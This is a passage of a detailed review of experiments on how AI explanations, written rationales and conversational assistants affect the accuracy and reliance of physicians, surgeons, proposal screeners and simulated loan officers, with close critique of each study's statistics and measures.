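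The main numbers appear to be the same in the preprint and the published article. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports from the published article that, with text, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Without text, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points. It also gives the same gains for physicians, 17.7 points with text and 25.8 with the prediction alone, and notes that the difference is not significant. The confidence intervals, the physicians' accuracy without AI and the detailed comparisons come from the preprint.

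Both versions report one benefit of text for physicians, a closer match between their confidence and their accuracy. In the preprint, the correlation was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, and it held up better with text than with the other displays when the AI was wrong. This would be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist. However, the result comes from few physicians and is one of many comparisons.

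### Expertise or a different task

Besides expertise, the two groups differed in their task and in the explanations they saw. The lay people chose between two answers, while the physicians had hundreds of possible answers. The lay people were right 70% of the time without help, so they could lose a lot of accuracy by following wrong advice. The prompt for physicians asked for an explanation suited to a general medical expert.

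The contrast looks less sharp once both groups' results include their uncertainty:

| Effect of text compared with the prediction alone, in points of accuracy (95% interval) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | +5.1 (−2.4 to 12.6) | −6.2 (−13.7 to 1.3) |
| Physicians | −10.0 (−22.1 to 2.1) | +2.8 (−9.3 to 14.9) |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the effects of text explanations on physicians and lay people differed by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the results do not rule out that text harmed physicians as much as lay people. When the advice was right, the effects differed by 15 points, just over the margin of error. The evidence for a difference is therefore stronger for right advice, which text helped lay people use but did not do the same for physicians. Neither comparison can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task.

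Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the experiment poorly, because the diagnosis these physicians had in mind was usually wrong, though it may well describe many consultations.

The medical students are a fairer comparison for the physicians, since both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (2.2 to 12.4).

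This measure does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every case where the AI's advice was wrong, and would then count as deferential. For a student who ignored the AI and was right 8% of the time, the chance would be about 81%. A small difference in diagnostic skill could produce the whole gap between students and physicians, even if both groups treated the AI in the same way. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice.

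The preprint does not show resistance to bad advice rising steadily with clinical experience. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were clearly less deferential, but those with 5 to 10 years and those with more than 20 were not. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, nevertheless describes resistance as scaling directly with experience.

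Whether people habitually check their first thought may also matter. Participants who did better on three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers were less often deferential, by 4.4 points for each additional point on the test (2.2 to 6.6). It is also unclear whether all the experts were physicians. The regression tables for the physicians include an estimate for people under 18, so at least one participant either gave a wrong age or was not a physician.

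The clearest comparison would give lay people and doctors the same photographs, possible answers and texts. Specialists have at least done a task similar to the lay people's. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanomas with an AI. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and benign lesions weighted equally, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them and fell for 20. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, such explanations also raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. Explanations can thus help specialists a little on average, but these figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

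### Seeing the AI's answer first

A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis before thinking about the case may look mainly for evidence that supports it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians deferred especially strongly when text was shown first.

The preprint overstates its results when it calls them clear evidence for asking people first. Final accuracy was almost the same whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's output. Answering first left lay people 0.5 points ahead (−1.7 to 2.6) and physicians 2.0 points behind (−9.1 to 5.0). Among physicians shown text, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI came first, but adjusting for their characteristics reduced this to 12 points (−4.4 to 28.6). Among physicians shown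 only the prediction, the order made no difference to this share. Among lay people, showing the AI first raised it by 7 to 10 points, with the smallest rise for text, and none of these differences was significant. An anchoring effect is still plausible and would matter if real.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found a small difference in the opposite direction. In the trial, 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a system based on GPT-4. In one group the AI gave its diagnoses first, and in the other the physician did. The system then compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference between the groups was not significant (−1.7 to 7.6), and years of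 experience made no difference either.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is consistent with the anchoring account, because GPT-4 alone scored 87% and physicians who anchored on its answers would usually benefit. To measure how much anchoring harms physicians' decisions, Everett and colleagues would have needed many more cases in which the AI was wrong.

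Their trial also revealed a problem with asking the doctor first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI had apparently anchored on the physician's diagnoses. A doctor who sees the AI agree may take this as independent confirmation, when the AI has partly repeated the doctor's own answer. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem because their classifier received only the photographs. A hospital that uses a language model could avoid it by having the model write its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's.

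## Surgeons ordering blood: acceptance and trust ratings

Before an operation, a doctor has to decide how much blood to have ready. Too little can endanger the patient, and too much ties up a scarce supply. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery used AI advice on this decision. They followed the advice most closely, and rated the system highest, when the advice came with both a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. This is good evidence that written explanations can change what experts do, but the measures don't show whether their decisions improved.

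### Three versions of the same advice

Each clinician used three versions of the system, in an order that varied between clinicians. One showed only the AI's result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added the written interpretation to the chart. Each version came with six vignettes (short descriptions of patients). The clinicians made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again.

The main measure was weight of advice. If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the AI recommends 6 and the surgeon then orders 5, the order has moved 3 of the 4 units toward the recommendation, a weight of 0.75.

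| Average for all 63 clinicians | Result only | Result and chart | Result, chart and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine the published averages for senior and junior doctors. The chart and the text each raised the weight of advice by about the same amount, but the chart changed scores more than the text did on all three questionnaires.

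No version showed the text without the chart, so it is unclear whether the text worked only by helping clinicians read the chart or would have worked just as well alone. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did include a text-only version but collected only ratings. On a five-point scale, 28 mental health experts rated how easy it was to interpret explanations of a model that predicts the risk of psychosis. A bar chart of symptoms scored 3.71, a narrative alone 4.08 and the two together 4.32.

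### Senior doctors and surgical departments

| Weight of advice | Result only | Result and chart | Result, chart and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (11 people) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency department (14) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Medical departments (24) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments (20) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

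The faculty, who were the most senior, gave the advice the least weight when they saw only the result. With the chart and text, they gave it as much weight as the residents, who were still in training. In the example above, an average faculty member would order 3.4 units after seeing only the result, 4.3 with the chart and 4.9 with both the chart and text.

This may mean that experienced doctors distrusted a number given without reasons and changed their minds once they could check the reasons. The explanations may also have made them less cautious than they should have been. The study had only 11 faculty members, so the size of the change is uncertain. The differences between versions were statistically significant for faculty (p = 0.001) and residents (p = 0.004) but not for fellows (p = 0.135). These tests do not show whether faculty changed more than residents did.

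The results from the surgical departments are a reason not to predict behaviour from trust ratings. Trust scores rose by 5.9 points there, compared with 4.2 in the medical departments. But the surgical departments' weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant (p = 0.67), while the medical departments' rose from 0.53 to 0.79. The groups are too small to show that surgeons resist written explanations.

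Across the whole sample, ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance. Similarly, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' attitudes to AI consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. It also found that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

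### Whether the advice deserved more weight

None of the four measures depends on whether the advice was right. The study's abstract does not mention giving surgeons deliberately wrong advice or comparing their orders with the blood patients needed. The greater acceptance could therefore reflect either well-calibrated trust or too much trust.

In the surgeon's example, the weight of advice is the same whether the patient turns out to need 6 units or 2, but the error in the order differs. If the patient needs 6 units, the average faculty member's order is 2.6 units too low with the result only and 1.1 too low with the chart and text. If the patient needs 2 units, the order is 1.4 too high with the result only and 2.9 too high with the chart and text.

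A simple model shows how accurate the AI would have to be for the extra weight to help. Assume that the clinician's errors and the AI's are unrelated and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If *h* is the typical size of the clinician's error (the root mean square), *a* is the AI's and *w* is the weight of advice, then

expected squared error = (1 − *w*)² × *h*² + *w*² × *a*².

The expected error is smallest when *w* = *h*² / (*h*² + *a*²). For example, if the clinician and the AI are equally accurate, the ideal weight is 0.5. The expected error grows equally fast on both sides of the ideal, so changing the weight reduces the expected error if the new weight is closer to the ideal than the old one.

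Adding the text to the chart raised the weight faculty gave the AI from 0.57 to 0.73. The text would help only if the ideal weight were above 0.65, the midpoint of those two values, which requires the faculty's typical error to be at least 36% larger than the AI's. That is possible but far from certain, because blood use is hard to predict. One earlier model for chest surgery explained only about 40% of the variation in how many red cells patients needed.

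The model also assumes that advice gets the same weight for every patient, so it leaves out any benefit from giving good advice more weight than bad.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for measuring acceptance of advice regardless of its quality. They tested different types of advice, not explanations, but their method would also suit blood orders. Five specialists first rated every treatment option for six difficult patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Then 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for some or all of these patients.

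Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from 47% without AI. If they had always accepted the recommendation, they would have done so only 32% of the time. The recommendation made physicians more likely to choose the exact treatment it named, and this effect did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these choices were top-rated much more often than choices further away. A doctor who moves partway towards the AI's advice may therefore be correcting it or being partly misled by it, and researchers need a reference answer to know which.

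Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan when the AI explained its advice. Their acceptance of the advice and their confidence did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that participants used the explanation as reassurance instead of checking the plan themselves. If doctors did the same with an AI explanation of blood needs, they might spend less time on the patient's record.

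### What the questionnaires measure

The trust questionnaire in the blood-ordering study comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). One of its eight items, as reprinted in *Features of Explainability* (2022), includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". No one should agree with this about an AI that makes mistakes, so a higher score is not always better. Other items are about whether the system is fast and whether the person likes using it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* assumes that people have considerable experience with a system before they rate it, but these clinicians had seen six vignettes per version.

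The satisfaction items refer to "the explanation", but the result-only version had none, so it was almost certain to score low. The rise from 27.0 with the chart to 31.9 with the text is more informative. In one item, clinicians rated whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app". This comes close to measuring calibrated trust, but it records only whether clinicians believe they can judge this, and they may be mistaken.

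On the usability questionnaire, clinicians' average agreement that the system had too much inconsistency fell from 2.49 to 1.84 on a five-point scale when they had the chart and text. An explanation cannot make predictions more consistent, but it can show why two similar patients received different advice. Clinicians' confidence in using the system also rose, from 2.75 to 3.49. Because everyone used all three versions, they may have guessed which one the researchers expected them to prefer.

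Later work tends to count these results as successes. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, cite the blood-ordering study for its higher acceptance, trust and usability scores, but don't say whether decisions improved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, counts higher acceptance and fewer overrides as positive behaviour, alongside appropriate reliance. It found such changes in 11 studies, and more trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI in 28.

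Some studies collect only ratings. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) showed 12 cardiologists reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Each report explained why a classifier had labelled a heartbeat normal or abnormal. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the report increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

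The survey did not have the cardiologists diagnose cases both with and without the reports, so it cannot show whether their added trust was justified. Both sample reports in the paper explain correct classifications. A harder test would include reports on the model's mistakes, such as the 6.4% of cases in which it confused two types of premature heartbeat, and measure whether the cardiologists found those reports less convincing. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation, but elsewhere they say it confirms that the reports solve the "black box" problem.

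### Trust and accuracy in the same experiment

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and accuracy. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI that explained its advice as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with key evidence highlighted. Each doctor judged 40 patients, half with a more reliable AI and half with one that made more errors. The doctors studied each case for up to 90 seconds, saw the AI's advice and then chose among three diagnoses.

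| Format | Trust (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 4.17 | 96.4% |
| Decision tree | 4.05 | 97.3% |
| Flowchart | 3.53 | 95.5% |
| Table | 3.02 | 96.8% |

Doctors trusted the AI most when it used highlighted text, and more of them preferred this format than any other (8 of 22). Several of their reasons were about familiarity, since chatbots and medical records already look like this. But the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Its effect on trust also didn't differ significantly between the more reliable AI and the less reliable one, so there was no sign that highlighted text raised trust only in the more reliable AI. The doctors did notice the difference in reliability, and gave the better AI 4.66 points and the worse one 2.72.

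The accuracy result is only weak evidence that the format makes no difference. The percentages imply that the doctors made only 31 errors in 880 diagnoses, between 6 and 10 per format, so no format had much room to improve on the others. The experiment also had no prediction-only condition, so it can't show whether any explanation helped. The trust ratings look odd too. The average of 4.66 had a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible on a scale from 1 to 5 only if nearly everyone gave the highest or lowest score.

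*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used a task with far more room for improvement. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They normally take measurements, but here they had to judge by eye. They first worked alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanations were heat maps and similar image details from other fetuses, not text.

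The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The additional improvement with the explanation was not significant. The published changes for each person give a 95% interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Since the stages always came in the same order, practice could also account for some of the improvement.

Weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, again not significantly. Because the true ages are known here, researchers can judge whether more weight would have helped. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, and the ideal weight under the formula above is about 0.76. The clinicians as a group therefore gave the AI slightly too little weight, even with explanations.

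Nicolson and colleagues also propose a measure that would work for blood orders. They count reliance as appropriate if a person moves towards the AI's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the person's first answer, and doesn't move towards it otherwise. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

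The effect varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. With explanations, six clinicians reduced their error by up to 7.1 days, and four increased theirs by up to 4.6 days. The clinician who improved by 7.1 days went from agreeing with the AI on 49% of images to 98%. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. This clinician said the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's estimates.

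Trust ratings did not rise with the explanations and may have fallen, although confidence rose very slightly. Clinicians who said the explanations helped them tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74), but the researchers asked for these opinions only afterwards. Age, experience and earlier attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to decide which clinicians should see the explanations.

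## Screening innovation proposals with and without AI rationales

In the blood-ordering study, written interpretations made clinicians follow the AI more closely, but the study's measures could not show whether their orders improved. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which written reasons had a similar effect on people screening proposals for health projects. Judges rated the same proposals separately, which gives some evidence on the quality of the screeners' decisions. The researchers' conclusions became more critical over time, and by 2026 they argued that the reasons led screeners to reject good proposals. The published figures are fairly good evidence that the reasons changed decisions, but much weaker evidence that they made decisions worse.

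### Five criteria and a strict AI

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connects start-ups that have a social purpose with funding. Its staff usually screen out about half of all proposals before outside reviewers score the rest. The experiment used 48 proposals, drawn at random from the 531 submitted to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. To pass, a proposal had to meet five criteria:

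1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The project has at least a prototype.
3. It addresses the question set by the challenge.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read it.

MIT Solve's screeners consider the second, third and fourth criteria objective, and the first and fifth subjective.

The 72 experts were 20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates, so they qualified through their ties to the programme rather than medical training. The 156 community screeners were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students or recent graduates from a leadership programme. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, but more than two thirds were students or recent graduates.

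Each person worked in two of three conditions, in random order, and judged 5 to 15 proposals in each. In one condition they saw no recommendation. In another they saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the proposal on each criterion, and in the third they also saw a written rationale for each verdict. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Everyone could open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so even the condition without recommendations involved some AI.

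For each criterion, GPT-4 explained its own assessment in a rationale of about 200 words. It received the proposal, the criterion and two examples from the previous year, and was told to reason step by step before giving the probability that the proposal met the criterion. (The published template describes the passing example as "filtered out" and the failing one as "filtered in", probably a mistake in the write-up.) Because the reasoning came first, it could influence the assessment, unlike the reasons GPT-4 gave after naming the melanoma in the radiology experiment. Lane and colleagues still regard the rationales as plausible justifications, not as insight into how the model works.

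For the prototype criterion, the prompt instructed GPT-4 to consider the project's stage of development, the number of people it serves, the countries where it operates and the team. For example, a rationale might say that the project is past the concept stage because 300 patients at two clinics are already testing the app and the team includes a nurse and a software engineer. A screener can check each of these facts in the application. For the fifth criterion, the prompt specified little more than that a proposal should be "of very high quality" and worth a reviewer's time, so a rationale would have fewer facts that a screener could check.

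The researchers deliberately made GPT-4 strict. They prompted it to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion, and they required a probability of at least 75% on every criterion, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals (42%), while screeners who did not see its recommendations passed 68%. These screeners agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of their decisions, only a little more than the roughly 46% expected if both had passed proposals at random at these rates.

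### Advice to pass and advice to reject

| Share of decisions that agree with GPT-4 | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes the proposal (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 rejects it on objective criteria (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4 rejects it on subjective criteria (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The AI's recommendation alone raised screeners' agreement with it by 19 points, and adding a written rationale raised agreement by only 2 more. Nearly all of the rationale's effect came from recommendations to reject on subjective criteria, where it raised agreement by 12 points (p = 0.006). It didn't significantly change agreement with rejections on objective criteria or with recommendations to pass. Screeners passed 68% of proposals without AI, 62% with recommendations alone and 57% with rationales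 added.

The reasons screeners gave for rejecting proposals changed in the same way. Among the 17 proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, screeners rejected about 33% on a subjective criterion when they saw only the recommendation and 43% when they also saw a rationale. The share they rejected on an objective criterion stayed at about 12%. Rationales thus affected decisions where screeners had the least to check them against, which fits the persuasion prediction.

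Later versions of the study emphasise that people followed advice to reject more than advice to pass, but part of this difference depends on the scale. The recommendation alone raised agreement by 22 percentage points when GPT-4 advised rejection and by 10 when it advised passing. The two effects are similar when measured in odds, which rose by a factor of about 2.4 for rejections and 2.1 for passes.

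The same caution applies to the rationales. They multiplied the odds of following a subjective rejection by about 1.6. The same factor would have raised agreement with advice to pass only from 88% to 92%, and the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. The evidence that rationales affect subjective and objective rejections differently is stronger than the evidence that they affect rejections and passes differently.

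The 12-point effect was also estimated from only 17 proposals, and the researchers modeled the effect as the same for all of them. If the effect varied between proposals with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 24 points.

### Experts and community screeners

There was no clear sign that expertise made people less susceptible to the rationales. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, adding a rationale raised agreement with the rejection by about 14 points among experts and 11 among community screeners. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 14 points, so experts may have been somewhat more or less susceptible than community screeners.

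Lane and colleagues' figures include an exception to their statement that the effects were consistent across both groups. When GPT-4 advised passing a proposal, the recommendation alone raised agreement by 7 points among experts and 14 among community screeners. With a rationale, the gains were 3 and 16 points, a significant difference between the groups. Experts therefore became more willing to reject proposals when they read GPT-4's reasons, but hardly more willing to pass them.

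Léonard Boussioux, one of the two lead researchers, told the Foster School of Business in *AI in the Driver's Seat* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but agreed with them most of the time. He also said the AI did not speed up their work, which fits the timing data. With rationales, people took about 2 seconds less per proposal than without AI, with a margin of error of 8 seconds. The five rationales came to around 1,000 words, more than most people can read in two and a half minutes, even if they ignore the proposal. Screeners must have skipped much of the text or neglected the application to read it.

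This time pressure is realistic for an organisation with thousands of applications, but it limits how far the result applies. A reviewer who can spend an hour on a proposal has time to compare a rationale with the evidence, and might reject more of the weak ones.

The researchers also used the number of mouse clicks as a sign of checking. Their regression does not show what they concluded, that screeners who engaged more with a proposal overrode GPT-4's objective rejections more often, especially when they had a rationale. More clicks were associated with more rejections in all three conditions, though the association was weaker with rationales (a coefficient of −0.11) than without AI (−0.39). Clicks are also a poor measure of careful reading, because rejecting a proposal required the extra step of selecting the criterion it failed.

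Participants rated their trust in the AI after the screening, and these ratings were only partly related to whether they followed its advice. Those who trusted the AI more were also more likely to follow its advice to pass a proposal. But when participants saw rationales, those who distrusted the AI followed its rejections about as often as those who trusted it.

### Whether screeners chose better proposals

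In a separate exercise, MIT Solve judges each rated six of the 48 proposals on fit with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and potential impact. If screeners sort proposals well, those they pass should have higher ratings than those they reject.

| Average rating of passed proposals minus that of rejected ones | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
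| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

People sorted the proposals better with the AI than without it, although the gain in impact with rationales was borderline. The 2024 paper also reports that screeners who saw only recommendations outperformed those who saw rationales, but the table gives little support for this. The two conditions differ by at most 0.07 points, with a standard error of about 0.05, and screeners who saw rationales did slightly better on feasibility.

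Rationales changed too few decisions to show clearly whether they helped or hurt accuracy. A 12-point shift on 17 of 48 proposals is about 4 decisions in 100, so it could change accuracy by at most 4 points, unless rationales also caused other changes that cancelled out. With about 1,000 decisions per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The finding of no improvement is therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

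### From "advantage" to "paradox"

The 2024 paper concentrated on how far people followed the AI and treated decision quality as supplementary, even though the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists decision quality among its outcomes. A conference version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), also emphasises influence, and its abstract gives no result on quality. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* calls the version with rationales "particularly effective", especially for subjective criteria, but the evidence it cites is that screeners followed it more, which does not show that they made better decisions.

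The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), focused on screening quality. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that both forms of AI advice led to better screening than no AI, but that rationales increased compliance without improving quality further. The paradox is that explanations meant to help people oversee the AI made them rely on it more. The researchers attribute this to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent across the five criteria. They also report "concerning evidence" that rationales may lead screeners to reject promising but unconventional proposals.

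By 2026 the team had reached firmer conclusions. The abstract of a November talk by Charles Ayoubi, in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*, describes an analysis that compares each decision with an independent expert benchmark. According to the abstract, recommendations alone improved decisions, but narrative explanations did not. The explanations substantially increased false negatives (good proposals that screeners rejected) because people disproportionately followed advice to reject. They also reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI, because persuasive text replaced independent checking.

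The experiment had not changed, with the same 228 people and 48 proposals, but the main measure had changed from agreement with GPT-4 to the quality of the decisions. The 2025 version reports that both forms of advice improved screening, while the 2026 abstract reports this only for recommendations without rationales. This could mean that rationales add nothing to the benefit of a recommendation, or that they cancel it. The judges' ratings in the 2024 paper fit the first reading better.

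The 2024 figures also suggest where the false negatives come from. If a good proposal were among the 17 that GPT-4 rejects on subjective criteria, and screeners treated it like the others, they would wrongly reject it 24% of the time without AI, 44% with the recommendation alone and 56% with the rationale as well. Of that 32-point increase, 20 points come from the recommendation and 12 from adding the rationale.

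Rationales would also make screeners reject more of the poor proposals in this group. If passing a poor proposal is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one, rationales do more good than harm as long as fewer than half of the 17 proposals are good. But passing a poor proposal only takes some of an MIT Solve reviewer's time, while rejecting a good one eliminates it from that year's challenge. If rejecting a good proposal is three times as serious, rationales help only if fewer than a quarter of the 17 are good.

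### A benchmark made of opinions

To count false negatives, researchers have to know which proposals are good. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the latest analysis used four experts' opinions as its benchmark, a small number for a question on which careful people disagree.

Suppose that each proposal has a true answer, and that each expert finds it 70% of the time. If the panel decides by majority and breaks ties at random, it will be right 78% of the time and wrong on about 10 of the 48 proposals. Random mistakes in this answer key would hide more than 40% of the difference between the conditions. But with so few proposals, these mistakes may not even out. If eight of GPT-4's 17 subjective rejections counted as mistakes, reversing the panel's decision on one of them would remove an eighth of the cases in which a screener could wrongly follow such a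 rejection.

The panel's mistakes may also be systematic. Experts who share GPT-4's preference for proposals that fit a standard rubric would count some of its rejections of unusual ideas as correct, so the benchmark would miss the loss that worries the researchers most. A panel that favors bold ideas would judge the same rejections more harshly.

The number of false negatives also depends on how many proposals the experts consider worth advancing. A strict screener will make far more false rejections if they approve 30 of the 48 proposals than if they approve only 20. MIT Solve can advance only about half of its proposals, so even a perfect screener might have to reject some that the experts like. People who read rationales passed fewer proposals, so counting false negatives makes them look worse even if they ranked the proposals equally well. The judges' ratings have a similar weakness.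 On three of the four qualities, the proposals that people rejected with rationales had higher ratings than those they rejected with the recommendation alone, but by less than 0.04 points. Stricter screening alone could produce these differences by moving borderline proposals into the rejected group.

A fairer test would compare the two conditions at the same pass rate, with more experts per proposal, and check whether the result holds for proposals that the experts agree on. Researchers could also follow the 48 projects to see which won funding or reached patients, although a project's success depends on luck and money as well as merit. Lending decisions can be judged more firmly because a borrower eventually repays or defaults.

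## Simulated loan decisions with written and conversational explanations

Most experiments on AI explanations in lending use lay people, who act as lenders or judge a lender's decision, so their results apply only indirectly to professionals. In the experiment that came closest to testing narrative explanations, some participants could question a language model about an AI's advice on loans. These participants kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong only 11% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw no explanation.

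### Five ways to explain the same advice

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave ten loan applications each to 306 people from Prolific, an online panel. An application consisted of eleven items, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's prediction, which was right for seven of the ten applicants, and could change their answer. What came with the prediction depended on the group:

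- nothing (the prediction-only condition)
- a dashboard with five kinds of explanation on separate tabs
- a simple chatbot that offered the same explanations through buttons and menus
- an adaptive chatbot that also related the explanations to the three items the participant had named as most important
- an assistant based on GPT-4, which participants could question in their own words

The dashboard had a SHAP chart, a plot of how a single item affects predictions in general, and the steps a decision tree takes to reach the prediction. It also showed the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction, and let people test their own changes. The GPT-4 assistant used the same tools and put their results into words. Comparing the GPT-4 group with the dashboard group is therefore close to comparing prose with charts that present the same information.

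| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Simple chatbot | Adaptive chatbot | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Followed right advice (implied) | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Followed wrong advice (implied) | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |

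The last two rows are calculated from the published accuracy and agreement rates, given that the AI made seven right and three wrong predictions. Even without explanations, participants followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Every form of explanation made them follow both right and wrong advice more often. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants in all five groups would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 70% of the time.

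The GPT-4 assistant made people follow wrong advice more often than the dashboard did, but hardly changed how often they followed right advice. The 18-point difference in how often they kept a right answer was statistically significant (95% interval roughly 5 to 31 points), but the 12-point difference between the GPT-4 assistant and the simple chatbot was not.

This is some of the most direct evidence that conversational prose can increase over-reliance, but it has several weaknesses. The findings on wrong advice depend on only three applicants. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so its participants may have differed from the others if they took part later. Participants in the GPT-4 group also took an average of 62 minutes to finish the study, compared with 34 in the dashboard group and 22 in the prediction-only group, so some may have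 accepted the advice because they were tired rather than because they found the conversation convincing.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they felt they understood the AI better than they did. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion in 2002, after asking people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down, step by step, how the devices work. Similarly, someone who reads that a poor credit history lowered a loan applicant's score may feel that they know how the AI decides, but be unable to predict its decision on the next applicant.

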